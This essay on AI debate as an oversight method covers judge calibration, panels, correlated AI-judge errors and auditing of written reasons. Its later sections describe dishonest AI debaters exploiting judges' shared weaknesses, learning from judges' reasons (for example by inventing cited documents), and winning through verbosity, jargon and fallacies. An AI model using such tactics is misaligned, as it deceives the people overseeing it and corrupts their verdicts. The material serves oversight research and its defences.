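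Researchers can use questions that specialists can answer and the judge can't to partly test whether her confidence would be reliable on questions that nobody can settle. They could train judges on stories, then test them on code and then on advanced physics, without giving feedback on code or physics. Suppose that when a judge says 90%, she is right 90% of the time on stories, 82% on code and 70% on physics. Nobody should then assume that her 90% is accurate on a question that even physicists can't settle. If she were right 90% of the time in all three subjects, there would be some reason to trust her 90% in a fourth, though the fourth might contain a kind of argument that the others didn't.

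There is reason to expect some decline on subjects with no text to quote, because judges who have learned to rely on quotations will have to learn another way to decide. In a survey by Khan and colleagues, 81% of the judges who replied said they relied mostly on quotations. AI judges also became less accurate when the researchers removed the quotations and left only the arguments.

Carro and colleagues tested a narrower kind of transfer by measuring whether a corrected belief carries over to a related question. This ought to be easier than carrying a skill over to a new subject. After a debate about one claim, they asked some judges about a different claim on the same topic. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the increase wasn't statistically significant.

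Some questions can be checked, but only with a lot of effort. The shop can test a code change directly, but it doesn't have the resources to test every one. The manager can pick a few changes at random for a full test and tell the judge the results. Each test catches any bug in that change and also shows how far to trust the judge on the untested changes.

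## Whether a panel decides better than one judge, and whether it should discuss

The shop's manager could show the debate to three people and go with the majority, instead of training one judge to make fewer mistakes. Judges on tournament panels also talk before they settle the result. Voting helps only if the judges are usually right and don't all make the same mistakes. There is less evidence that talking helps.

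### What a majority vote can do

Suppose three judges are each right with probability p, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right when all three judges are right or exactly two of them are, which has a probability of

p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

If three judges make errors independently and each is right 70% of the time, their majority vote is right 78.4% of the time. With nine such judges, it is right 90.1% of the time. The Marquis de Condorcet described this effect in 1785. He also showed that larger panels do worse when each judge is right less than half the time. If each judge is right 45% of the time, a panel of three is right 42.5% of the time and a panel of nine 37.9%.

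The gain shrinks if the judges think alike. Suppose the three 70% judges share a single judgment half the time, perhaps because the same phrase impressed them all, and judge independently the rest of the time. The panel's accuracy is then halfway between 70% and 78.4%, which is 74.2%.

Judges who never meet can still make the same mistakes, because some debates are more misleading than others. In a hypothetical set of 100 debates, each judge has a 90% chance of being right in 75 of them. In the other 25, the wrong side has a very convincing story, and each judge has only a 10% chance. Each judge is right 70% of the time overall, but a panel of three is right only 73.6% of the time. No panel, however large, can do better than 75%, because extra judges make the wrong verdict even more likely in the misleading debates.

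This creates a problem for calibration rounds, which teach every judge the same standard. Suppose a course raises each judge's accuracy from 70% to 73%, but the judges now share a single judgment half of the time and judge independently the rest. A majority vote of three trained judges would be right 77.5% of the time, slightly less often than a majority vote of three untrained judges who make independent mistakes. The course would help a judge who works alone, but not this panel.

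### People judging in groups

Carro and colleagues tested how panels of people judge AI debates. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific developments such as nuclear fusion and images of black holes. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one of the statements over three rounds, in turns of up to 100 words. In each condition, roughly half the judges began with a false belief about the general topic, for instance that nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft.

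The study split its 507 participants between five conditions. In three, people worked alone and either consulted a single AI, judged a debate, or judged a debate and then answered a question about a related claim. In the fourth, groups of two to four people judged the same debate separately and then discussed it in an online chat room. In the fifth, one person discussed the debate with two AI judges, which argued for opposite statements. The participants didn't know who or what they were talking to.

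Each human group was coordinated by one of the researchers, who posted neutral prompts written in advance, encouraged everyone to contribute and closed the discussion after three to ten minutes. The coordinator had no vote, and the group didn't have to agree. Participants in the group conditions gave an answer and a confidence rating before the debate, after it and again after the discussion.

The researchers calculated the group votes afterwards, without anyone actually voting. They took people from three of the conditions who had seen the same debate, sorted them into 72 groups of three, and used the answers they had given before any discussion to work out how each group would have voted. They also calculated a weighted vote, in which more confident judges counted for more.

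| | Before the debate | After the debate | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single judges (92 people) | 41.3% | 57.6% | |
| Majority vote (72 groups) | 43.1% | 62.5% | |
| Confidence-weighted vote (same 72 groups) | 45.8% | 65.3% | |
| Discussion among people (127 people) | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Discussion with two AI judges (105 people) | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

The two voting methods finished with the highest accuracy, and both gained a statistically significant 19.4 points. But the significance test compared each group's vote before and after the debate, so it shows that debate helped the groups, not that groups judge better than individuals. The gains are also hard to compare because starting accuracy differed by as much as 11 points.

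In the three conditions that supplied the votes, 58.6% of individual judges were right after the debate. According to the formula for majority votes, the majority of three independent judges of that ability would be right 62.8% of the time. The voting groups were right 62.5% of the time. The figures are close, but with only 72 groups the margin of error is about 11 points either way, so the match could easily be a coincidence.

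After the debate, weighting the votes by confidence gave the right answer in 47 groups, compared with 45 without weighting. Weighting also gave the right answer in two more groups before the debate, so it did not increase the gain from debating. Carro and colleagues call their multi-judge results preliminary.

### What the discussion added

The discussion itself made almost no difference to accuracy. Of the 127 people in the human groups, six switched from the wrong answer to the right one and seven switched the other way. Their average confidence still rose, from 65.8 to 71.1 out of 100. That could mislead the shop's manager if they use the judges' confidence to decide which code changes need testing. The small gain among people who talked to AI judges was not statistically significant.

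Only 13 people changed their minds, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. The judges also had little to tell each other, because they had all just read the same short text. Mei changed her ranking because the other judges had heard something she missed, and a debate with eight live speeches gives judges many more chances to miss something. Judges of a long debate about code might each check different lines, so a discussion could give the panel information that no single judge had. This experiment wasn't designed to test whether discussion helps in that situation.

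Earlier research on crowds was more encouraging about discussion. Carro and colleagues based their discussion groups partly on *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2018). Carro and colleagues say that study found that one minute of discussion in small groups made the combined answers more accurate than independent individual judgments.

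The two results may not conflict, because Navajas and colleagues studied estimates. Someone who hears a good argument can move an estimate part of the way towards the truth, and even a small move improves the average. A judge choosing between two answers can only switch or not. Navajas and colleagues also combined the conclusions of several groups, so if discussion led one group to a mistake, the others could offset it. A tournament debate has only one panel, so no other group can offset its mistakes. If the manager could find nine judges, three separate panels of three would be closer to the design that worked than one panel of nine.

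### AI judges that make the same mistakes

AI judges are easier to assemble in large numbers, but they are far from independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models had to classify the second sentence as following from the first, contradicting it or doing neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 human annotators chose.

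Individually, the models were right between 64% and 72% of the time. Kohli simulated a panel of independent judges with the same individual error patterns, and it was right about 94% of the time. The real panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member alone.

To express this as a number of independent votes, Kohli used a formula from survey statistics. If k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, then

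effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

The correlation φ between two judges' errors is 0 when the errors are independent and 1 when the judges always err together. Here it was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 independent judges. With the same correlation, five judges would be equivalent to about two independent judges, and adding more judges could never raise the figure above 2.6.

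Choosing models from different companies did not solve the problem, and the three most strongly correlated pairs each paired models from different companies. Asking the models to reason step by step increased the correlation. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy. Removing a judge improved the panel's accuracy in six of nine cases.

Kohli also tested the models on a task closer to judging a debate, in which they picked the better of two answers. The panel was right 92.7% of the time, and its best member was right 95.5% of the time. A developer would need questions with known answers to identify the best member, but might then do better using that model alone.

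People seem to make more varied mistakes than AI judges do. Kohli estimated that panels of human annotators have about twice as many effective votes as the AI panel. But the comparison favours people, because the human majority defined the correct answer, so a mistake that most people shared would have counted as correct.

Asking one model repeatedly is even less useful. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026), AI models compared pairs of answers from a benchmark designed to be difficult for judges. The smallest model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. The correlation between repeated votes was at least 0.94 for models from that family and about 0.7 for another. Panels of different models also did worse than independent judges would have.

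Kenton and colleagues took eight votes from their AI judge on each exchange. Those votes probably all shared the judge's weaknesses, such as its bias toward long critiques.

Neither Kohli nor Yang and colleagues had their panels judge AI debates, and newer models may make more varied mistakes. But the method also applies to people, so a tournament that ran a calibration round on questions with known answers could calculate φ for its judges and see whether the course had raised it.

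### When AI judges confer

Carro and colleagues also ran panels of AI judges on their science debates. They gave some judges a true belief about the general topic and others a false one. Judges with the true belief outnumbered the others by one in half of the panels, and were outnumbered by one in the other half. Most panels used only copies of Claude Sonnet 4. The diverse panels drew on five models, and their judges had different personas, such as a particular religion or political affiliation.

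| Panel | Before the debate | After the debate | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three copies, majority vote | 50.5% | 53.8% | |
| Three copies, weighted vote | 52.5% | 55.3% | |
| Three copies, discussion | 51.1% | 50.5% | 50.0% |
| Three copies, forced consensus | 50.8% | 49.0% | 44.0% |
| Three diverse judges, discussion | 59.9% | 59.5% | 63.1% |
| Seven copies, majority vote | 52.5% | 56.3% | |
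| Seven copies, weighted vote | 63.1% | 62.1% | |
| Seven copies, discussion | 50.5% | 50.9% | 48.1% |
| Seven diverse judges, discussion | 61.3% | 58.3% | 64.3% |

The scores near 50% mostly result from this design. When three copies voted after the debate, panels were right 95.5% of the time if most judges had been told to believe the truth, and 12.1% of the time if most had been told to believe a falsehood. The vote usually preserved the belief most judges had been given. Seven judges were not significantly more accurate than three under any of the methods.

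Forcing the judges to agree did the most harm. Panels whose majority held the true belief fell from 92.6% to 81.9% during the discussion. Part of this may come from the scoring, because the researchers counted panels that couldn't agree as wrong. These made up 4.1% of panels, which might account for most of the overall fall of 4.9 points.

Discussion also put pressure on the minority. In panels of three copies, judges in the minority changed their answer 25.1% of the time and judges in the majority 8.2%. When the panel had to agree, the figures were 53.8% and 5.1%. This is a problem if minority judges give up right answers more often than wrong ones, as they did in panels of seven copies. Those with the true belief gave up the right answer 16.5% of the time, while those with the false belief accepted it 8.6% of the time. In diverse panels of seven, the pattern was reversed, with rates of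 11.1% and 27.8%.

Seven diverse judges lost 3 points of accuracy during the debate and gained 6 from their discussion, so they finished 3 points above where they started. It isn't clear whether the different models or the different personas helped. The study didn't test voting with diverse panels, so a simple vote might have done as well as the discussion.

Yang and colleagues saw much larger changes when they paired a weak AI judge with a strong one and let the two argue. One small model's accuracy rose by about 30 points. But another weak model reached 89.7% when paired with the strongest judge on that benchmark, which scored 90.0% alone, so the weak judge may have just deferred to the strong one. The program also recorded any unreadable first answer as a vote for option A and didn't log how often this happened, so some of the improvement may not have come from the discussion.

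WUDC's preference for consensus is milder than the rule the AI judges had to follow, because a university panel can settle a disagreement by voting and unpersuaded judges should keep their view. It is hard to tell whether this is enough to protect a minority that is right, because ballots don't show whether a judge who switched was persuaded or gave in.

### Debaters who look for shared weaknesses

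Carro and colleagues assigned each of their debaters a statement to argue for and did not train them against the panel. In *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026), Voudouris, Witte and Akata consider debaters that can choose what to claim. Their theoretical argument, as Carro and colleagues summarise it, is that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win, and that diverse juries may reduce the risk.

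A hypothetical example shows why diversity among judges would matter. Suppose a debater can choose from 1,000 false claims, and each judge would believe 100 of them. If each judge's 100 are an independent random selection, about 28 claims would fool a majority of three judges, and about one would fool a majority of nine. If all the judges would believe the same 100, those 100 claims would fool a panel of any size.

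Even against the diverse panel of nine, about one lie still works, and training is good at finding such lies. Voudouris and colleagues therefore think the important measure of a jury is how it does against the worst claim a debater could make. Carro and colleagues measured how panels do on average, and acknowledge the difference.

A unanimous verdict also means something different if one trick can fool every judge. The standard theory of collective verdicts treats judges as independent, so each extra vote for a conclusion makes it more likely to be true. *When Consensus Acquits*, a paper about the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Judaism, argues that the theory leaves out cases in which someone can capture the judges.

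Suppose nine independent judges are each right 70% of the time, except that in one debate in every hundred a debater finds a trick that fools all nine. The trick produces a wrong unanimous verdict in 1% of debates, while all nine judges are right in only about 4%, so about a fifth of unanimous verdicts would be wrong. Only about 0.3% of eight-to-one verdicts would be wrong, because the trick would have fooled all nine judges.

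Judges who are usually right would agree honestly much more often, so their unanimity is less suspicious. In Kohli's main test, the nine AI judges were right on 90.9% of the items on which they all agreed and on 63.1% of the others. Unanimous verdicts were more reliable, but about one in eleven was wrong, and independent judges would almost never have been unanimously wrong. The manager should therefore include some unanimous verdicts among the code changes she picks for a full test.

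The Sanhedrin also made it harder to convict than to acquit. According to *When Consensus Acquits*, a majority of one was enough to acquit a defendant, but a conviction took a majority of two. The shop could copy this by requiring a majority of at least two to approve a code change, which means a panel of three would have to be unanimous. If the judges decide independently and each approves 30% of faulty changes, a simple majority would let 21.6% of them through, and the stricter rule only 2.7%. But if each judge approves 70% of sound changes, the stricter rule would also cut the share of sound changes approved from 78.4% to 34.3%. That might be acceptable for a payment system, where the rejected changes can still be tested. The stricter rule wouldn't help against a trick that fools all three judges.

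### Rules for a panel

The best-supported rule is to have each judge write down a verdict before the panel confers. This takes almost no effort, and the written verdicts can later be used to check whether discussion improved the judges' decisions and whether the judges tend to make the same mistakes. World Schools judges already do this under the 2025 rules, but a university panel's single ballot doesn't preserve each judge's initial verdict.

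Each judge should also write down a probability. Among people, weighting votes by confidence did at least as well as simple voting, but its advantage was only two groups out of 72. Before giving confident judges' votes more weight, organisers should use questions with known answers to check that those judges are right more often. AI judges with a false belief were less confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones.

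If the judges then confer, they should vote again in private, and nobody should have to agree. The evidence against forced consensus comes from AI judges with assigned beliefs, but no result for people supports forcing it. The discussion would probably be most useful if the judges began by saying what each had checked. In the shop's debate, one judge might have looked up the phone app's settings while another had read only the checkout page.

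The experiments provide little evidence about who should lead a panel. Carro and colleagues used a neutral coordinator in every human group, so their results can't show whether a chair who also votes would have done worse. A tournament chair decides which disagreements the panel discusses and for how long, which gives the chair more influence than one vote. When chairs are the best judges available, as tournament organizers intend, this influence may improve the result. An overseer could keep the chair's expertise and reduce the risk of the chair swaying the other judges by having everyone write down a verdict at the same time and the chair reveal theirs last.

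Selecting judges for a panel also differs from selecting them one at a time. Three judges who are each right 75% of the time but always agree are still right only 75% of the time together, while three independent judges who are each right 70% of the time are right 78.4% of the time by majority vote. The manager might therefore do better with a programmer, someone who runs the payment system and someone who handles customers' complaints than with the three programmers who scored highest on the same test, as long as each is right more than half the time on this kind of question.

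Three judges is a reasonable starting number. Going from three to seven made no reliable difference to the AI panels, and each extra judge makes a verdict more expensive. Training labels require a huge number of verdicts, so it makes sense to combine separate votes without discussion. The manager deciding about one code change has time for a ten-minute discussion, and if the discussion changes the result, she can ask which fact changed it and look that fact up herself.

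## Whether stated reasons make a decision checkable

If the manager asks a judge which fact changed her mind, the judge may give an honest answer that is wrong. People often don't know why they preferred one option to another, yet they can usually supply a plausible reason. The manager can check whether the fact is true, but that won't show whether it decided the verdict.

Giving a reason for decision can serve four purposes. It can make judges think harder, because they know they will have to explain themselves. It can also let other people check the verdict, teach the debaters to do better, and persuade the losers that the result was fair. All four matter in a tournament. An overseer mainly wants judges who think carefully and verdicts that others can check. It matters little whether a losing AI system accepts the result, and teaching it what persuades the judge may do harm.

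An explanation that suits the losing team may not suit an auditor. WSDC's 2023 training advises judges to show confidence in their decision, spend equal time on both teams and balance praise with criticism. This makes sense when the audience is a team of teenagers who have just lost. But a judge who sounds certain after being only 55% sure conceals doubt that the auditor needs to know about, and equal time can obscure that one argument settled the debate. An overseer would do better to have each judge write a separate record for the auditor than to rely on a recording of the oral adjudication.

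### Whether explaining makes judges think harder

Psychologists define accountability as the expectation of having to justify oneself to someone. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews research on when this expectation reduces bias, has no effect or makes bias worse. Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment, and that only "quite specialized, carefully crafted forms" make people more self-critical.

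In all of those forms, people know before they decide that they will have to explain themselves. They respect the audience, which is well informed and has a legitimate reason to ask, but they don't know its views. They are also under no pressure to defend something they have already said or done.

The usual explanation is that people avoid mental effort when they can. Someone who knows the audience's opinion can adopt it, and someone who has already taken a position can look for arguments to defend it. If neither is possible, the best preparation is to anticipate a critic's possible objections by looking for faults in one's own reasoning.

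Tournament judges meet some of these conditions. They know from the start that they will have to explain the result to people who heard the debate. But a panellist who hopes for promotion depends partly on the chair's rating and may try to guess the chair's view. Having the chair speak last would help.

Writing down an initial call creates a different problem, because it commits the judge to a position before the discussion. WUDC's practice of not penalising judges who change their minds probably helps. An overseer could also keep the initial calls sealed until the panel has finished, so that no judge has to defend theirs in front of the others.

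Judges can be held accountable for how they reached a verdict or for whether it was right. Most researchers have favoured the first kind of accountability, which is the only kind available on questions that nobody can answer. If the shop later tests a code change, its judges can be held accountable for both.

This research didn't involve judges of AI debates, and it doesn't support a general rule that more explanation is better. A National Academies chapter on intelligence analysis warns that accountability is "no panacea" and recommends testing any particular form of it in controlled field trials before relying on it. A trial with debate judges could use questions with known answers and tell only half of the judges that they will have to explain their verdicts.

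### Court judges and their first answers

Courts relied on written reasons long before debating tournaments did. In *Blinking on the Bench*, Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2007) argue that trial judges should write reasons more often because judges tend to go with their first impression.

In one study, 252 Florida trial judges tried three short puzzles, each with an obvious but wrong answer. In one puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but 69% of the judges said 10 cents and 28% got it right. On average the judges solved 1.23 of the three puzzles, about as many as students at selective universities. Years on the bench made no measurable difference.

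The judges who said 10 cents also thought the puzzle was easy. On average they guessed that 91% of their colleagues would solve it, while those who got it right guessed 65%. A judge who finds a debate easy to decide may therefore have missed something.

Guthrie and colleagues found that judges followed their intuition on legal problems as well as on the conference puzzles. For instance, an absurdly high settlement demand affected how much they awarded in damages. *Judging the Judiciary by the Numbers* (Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2017) reviewed a wider range of studies and also concluded that judges rely heavily on intuition.

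In one exception, knowing the outcome did not sway judges deciding whether there were sufficient grounds for a search. Guthrie and colleagues suggest that the detailed legal rules on searches may have protected them from hindsight bias. If so, a specific standard, such as "reject the change if any route can still charge a customer twice", should help a debate judge more than a request to be careful.

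Guthrie and colleagues hope that writing an opinion will make judges test their first impressions. When there is no time for a written opinion, they suggest that judges state their reasons before announcing the ruling. Tournament judges usually announce the result first, but they could still write their explanation before settling on a result.

The evidence that giving reasons improves decisions is mixed. In one experiment that Guthrie and colleagues cite, people who had to give reasons estimated the length of the Amazon more accurately but were worse at predicting which advertisements others would like. Deciding whether code works is more like estimating a river's length, since it depends on facts and analysis instead of taste. But the case for written opinions still rests on such experiments and on what judges report about their own writing, not on a comparison of rulings made with and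 without written opinions.

### Reasons for choices that people didn't make

Even a judge who thinks hard may misreport what persuaded her. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) demonstrated this in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

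Participants noticed only 13% of the 354 switches at once, and no more than 26% on the most generous count. After many of the switches they missed, they explained a choice they hadn't made, sometimes citing features that only the face they had rejected had. Raters who didn't know which explanations followed a switch found them just as confident, detailed and emotional as the rest. Johansson, Hall and Sikström (2006) compared the wording of the two kinds of explanation by computer in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know* and also found very few differences. They call the failure to notice a switch "choice blindness".

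*Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) disputes that people fail to notice when their choices are switched. In a computer test with 64 people, the experimenters switched eight of each person's choices. Participants immediately pointed out 56% of the switches with colour photographs and 60% with faces. When the experimenters revealed the trick and asked which pairs had been switched, participants correctly picked out about two-thirds of the switches they had let pass. Their pupils had also widened when they saw the wrong picture, even if they said nothing, which suggests surprise. Some had assumed that they had pressed the wrong key, and others that the switches were part of the experiment.

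Picking out a switched pair afterwards doesn't prove that someone noticed the switch at the time. With faces, participants identified only 29% of the switches they hadn't mentioned. But an auditor has a problem whether or not people noticed. Ten people in the photograph experiment never mentioned a switch, and eight of them later said they had given reasons for choosing pictures they hadn't chosen. If they did notice, they knew which pictures they had preferred and still made a plausible case for the others.

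When people don't notice that their choice has been switched, their explanations don't always fit the new choice. In *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, an experiment on investments and pensions, 62% of the responses from people who missed a switch stuck to their original preferences, and 20% implied that those preferences had changed significantly.

*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) applies the method to the comparisons that developers use to train AI systems. Fifty people chose between pairs of AI-written texts, and the experimenters switched four of each person's choices. Thirty-nine people missed all four, so at least 78% of the 200 switches went undetected. Some of their explanations fitted the switched text, while others still described the text they had chosen. An auditor could catch a wrong label by noticing that the explanation describes the other text, but the usual training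 process collects only the label.

These experiments mostly asked about preferences, often between similar options, and gave participants no transcript to cite. In the 2025 experiments, people who were more confident in a choice were more likely to object when it was switched. A judge who has spent ten minutes checking code may well understand the reasons for her verdict better than those participants understood the reasons for their choices. But nobody seems to have tested this on debate judges, so an auditor shouldn't take a sincere reason as proof of what caused a verdict.

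### What an auditor can test

An auditor can find many bad verdicts without knowing what the judge was thinking. The easiest test is to compare the reasons with the transcript. Mei's initial reason for ranking closing government first, that nobody had dealt with the argument about fines, would have quickly failed this test. The auditor should also ask whether the judge checked a claim or only repeated it, a distinction Elasky and colleagues drew when they reviewed their AI judge's verdicts. A log of the files each judge opened would be better evidence of this than the judge's word, because people can claim to have checked things they didn't.

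The auditor can then see whether the judge applied the stated standard. If one faulty route is enough to reject the code change, a judge who approves it because A "won more of the arguments" has used the wrong test. A form that makes judges answer each part of the standard in turn would make this mistake easier to spot. In a medical study that Guthrie and colleagues cite, a computerised reminder system cut the share of unsafe diagnostic work-ups from 45.2% to 32.7%. They also warn that judges given a list of factors sometimes base their decision on just a few of them.

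A good explanation answers the losing side's best point. The auditor should read the debate and choose that point before reading the judge's reasons, because a well-written explanation can make an important argument seem minor. The auditor can also compare the judge's initial and final verdicts. If they differ, the judge should be able to name something specific that came up in between.

Reasons can pass all of these tests and still support the wrong answer. A fluent writer or a language model could probably write acceptable reasons for either side of a close debate. To measure this problem, the organisers can use debates whose correct answers are known and give auditors two explanations of each, one for each verdict. If the auditors pass explanations for the wrong verdict as often as explanations for the right one, their approval is no evidence of which verdict is right.

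The choice of auditors also matters, because outsiders are less likely to share the habits of the judges they review. Guthrie and colleagues suggest that every two years, three experienced judges from elsewhere visit a court, read the rulings and transcripts from a few recent cases, and give each judge feedback.

### A record of one debate

*Models of Humans for Adjudicating AI Debate*, a research project on how people judge AI debates, proposes recording the full dialogue, the debaters' evidence and the reasoning behind the judgment. An auditor would also need the judges' initial decisions, their votes and the correct answer, if it becomes known.

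Suppose a programmer, an engineer who runs the payment system and someone who handles customer complaints judge the debate about the shop's code. They have agreed to reject the change if any route can still charge a customer twice. The first part of their record lists the claims that mattered, with their line numbers in the transcript.

| Line | Debater | Claim | Checked by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | A | The payment provider keeps reference numbers for a month | Nobody |
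| 14 | A | The checkout page creates the number only once | Engineer |
| 19 | B | The phone app's code creates a new number for every request | Programmer |
| 23 | A | The app no longer uses that code | Nobody |
| 26 | B | The app's current settings still point to that code | Programmer |

The second part shows how likely each judge thought it was that the change worked, how they voted and why.

| Judge | Before discussion | After discussion | Vote | Main reason |
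|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer | 15% | 10% | Reject | Lines 19 and 26 show that the app can still charge twice |
| Engineer | 60% | 25% | Reject | Had checked only the checkout page; line 26 changed her mind |
| Complaints handler | 55% | 55% | Approve | Believed line 23; could not tell whether the settings in line 26 were in use |

The record ends with the result of a test done two days after the panel rejected the change. The tester forced a timeout in the phone app and counted two charges.

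Even before the test, an auditor can open the code and check whether B quoted lines 19 and 26 accurately. She can also see that the majority applied the agreed standard, since one faulty route was enough, and that line 26 answers A's best reply. One more check would settle the dissent's question of whether those settings are in use.

She can also see that the discussion reversed the result, because two of the three judges initially thought the change probably worked. Combining their first probabilities gives a different picture. If the change was as likely as not to work beforehand, and the judges were well calibrated and made independent mistakes, the odds that it worked were

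(0.15 / 0.85) × (0.60 / 0.40) × (0.55 / 0.45) ≈ 0.32,

which is a probability of about 24%. The panel could have reached the right verdict without talking, by weighting the judges' confidence.

The entry for line 6 didn't affect this verdict, but it could be useful later. If the shop fixes the phone app and resubmits the change, the next panel should first find out how long the provider really keeps the numbers.

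The auditor can't tell whether the settings changed the engineer's mind or she deferred to a confident programmer, because the engineer might have written the same reason in either case. The auditor also can't tell whether the programmer's first decision came from the quoted code or from B's confident writing.

The shop could help answer this by showing new judges the same debate without lines 19 and 26. If they reject the change just as often, those lines probably weren't what persuaded people. With an AI judge, the shop could run the same model many times on both versions. The test isn't perfect, because another argument in the debate might be enough to justify the verdict on its own.

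The tester's result supports the majority's reason as well as its verdict, because the failure occurred in the phone app, where B said it would. If the app had worked and the checkout page had failed, the panel would have been right for the wrong reason, and the same reasoning might have led it to approve the next faulty change. One outcome is very weak evidence of how good each judge is, but with a few hundred the shop could measure each judge's accuracy and calibration.

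A large set of records can also reveal influences that no judge mentions. Suppose the shop collects 200 verdicts on known-answer questions, and the wordier debater has the right answer in exactly half of them. If length has no effect on the judges, the wordier debater should win about 100 times, give or take 14. If that debater wins 130 times, length or something correlated with it is almost certainly influencing the verdicts, even if every judge gives respectable reasons that never mention it.

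When outcomes are unknown, a record of the judges' reasons helps least with obfuscated arguments. The judges may quote every line accurately and answer every objection that B raised, but the argument may still contain a flawed step that B couldn't find. The auditor would probably miss it too.

### What reasons teach the debaters

Tournament debaters learn from the judge's explanation. If an AI debater learns from such explanations during training, it may learn to be right more often or to fool the judge.

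A verdict of win or lose carries at most one bit of information, but a written reason can carry far more. Suppose one of 1,000 possible tactics would get a false claim past the judge. A debater that tried them one at a time would need about 500 debates, on average, to find it. But if the judge writes that she believed the debater because it cited the payment provider's documentation, the debater can learn the tactic from a single debate. This teaches the debater to cite real documents if the judge always opens them, but it may learn to invent them if she never does.

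People also argue differently when they know what the listener wants to hear. According to *Accountability*, Psych Safety's summary of an early paper by Tetlock, he thought researchers should study multiple advocacy, in which people from different parts of an organisation argue before its leaders. It is crucial that the leaders keep their own views to themselves. Training an AI debater on its judge's reasons would reveal the judge's views to the debater.

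Honest debaters could benefit from judges' reasons too. In almost half of the wrong verdicts that Michael and colleagues reviewed, the honest debater had failed to use good evidence, and a judge's explanation might have shown them what was missing. But the same explanation would help the dishonest debater. No experiments seem to have compared debaters trained with and without judges' reasons, so it is hard to say whether honest or dishonest debaters would gain more.

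Developers can record a judge's reasons for auditors to read and withhold them from training, which requires only the result or each side's share of the votes. They can store the reasons where the training program can't read them, and keep them out of the debaters' instructions and the data used to train later models. If the judge is an AI model that reasons step by step before it votes, they can treat that reasoning the same way.

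This takes little effort and deals with most of the extra risk. Debaters can still learn a judge's weaknesses through wins and losses, as happened in Kenton and colleagues' 2026 training runs, where the critic's objections grew longer because the judge favoured length. A judge who asks questions during the debate also reveals some of her thinking. Auditors therefore still need to look for tactics that become more common during training and seem to win regardless of the truth.

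Developers should also be careful about rewarding judges for their reasons. An AI judge rewarded whenever an auditor approves its explanation will learn to write what auditors like, which may have little to do with how it decides. It would be safer to reward judges for answering correctly when the answer is already known, and to use the audits to find faults. Changing the auditors from time to time would make their preferences harder to learn.

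Withholding the judge's reasons from debaters also has a drawback, because a losing debater is well placed to notice that the judge misread its argument. Developers could recover some of this checking by showing the reasons to a saved copy of the debater and asking it to point out mistakes. The auditor would check any reported mistake against the transcript, and the developers would never use the copy or its answers in training.

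## Whether trained judges hold up against AI debaters, and at what cost

Even if developers keep a judge's reasons out of training, AI debaters still learn from who won. Student debaters do too, but one who debates 100 times a year for four years gets only 400 verdicts. A training run might include tens of thousands, and the training algorithm uses all of them to make winning more likely.

Nobody seems to have trained AI debaters to persuade experienced tournament judges. The closest evidence comes from researchers who planted known tricks in debates, compared AI systems with champion debaters, or trained AI debaters to persuade an AI judge.

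### Tricks planted in a debate

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether a debater can win people over by changing its style of argument. They used four detective stories with known culprits, about a missing quarterback, necklace, briefcase and school trophy. In each debate, one AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused the innocent suspect whom readers of the story had suspected most. Each side described the case, made its accusation and then answered the other, using only facts from the story. The judges read the debate but not the story.

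The researchers wrote one plain version of each debate, then rewrote one side's accusation and reply using one of four manipulations. The manipulation helped the debater who was right in half of the cases and the debater who was wrong in the other half. Two attempts at each combination produced 64 manipulated debates, in addition to the four plain ones.

Each of 400 people recruited online judged one debate, with a 50-cent bonus for picking the culprit. Excluding people who read implausibly fast or failed a question about the story left 369 verdicts. Judges chose the first speaker 66.9% of the time when the first speaker used a manipulation, and 49.7% of the time when the second speaker did. The average shift towards the side using the manipulation is half of this gap, or 8.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2.

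| Manipulation | What the debater did | Shift (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Kept fitting later arguments around the facts it had presented first | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacies | Relied on a reasoning error, such as claiming that only two explanations were possible | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | Used legal or forensic terms that added nothing | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
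| Verbosity | Used many more words and an extra reason to make the same case | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |

None of the four kinds of manipulation had a statistically significant effect by itself. Only 72 to 76 people judged each kind, so the experiment shows that such manipulations work on average but not which ones do.

The plain debates don't quite fit this pattern, because judges chose the first speaker in 70.8% of them, slightly more often than when that speaker used a manipulation. With only 72 judges, this difference could easily be chance, but it makes the evidence weaker for manipulations by the first speaker than for those by the second.

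Liu and colleagues also tested each manipulated debate on six AI models and kept it only if at least one model switched to the manipulated side and none switched away from it. Otherwise they generated a new version. In the trophy story, after one jargon-filled accusation of the innocent suspect, the number of models answering correctly fell from five out of six to none. The 8.6 points therefore apply to manipulation that had already worked on at least one AI judge, and ordinary jargon might have less effect. But an AI debater in training would also keep whatever works, and would have far more attempts.

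The judges were right about 51% of the time in both the plain and the manipulated debates, no better than guessing. They couldn't look anything up, and Liu and colleagues had picked an innocent suspect who seemed guilty. The experiment shows how easily debaters can sway people who have little information, but it is much weaker evidence about a programmer who can open the shop's code and check a quoted line.

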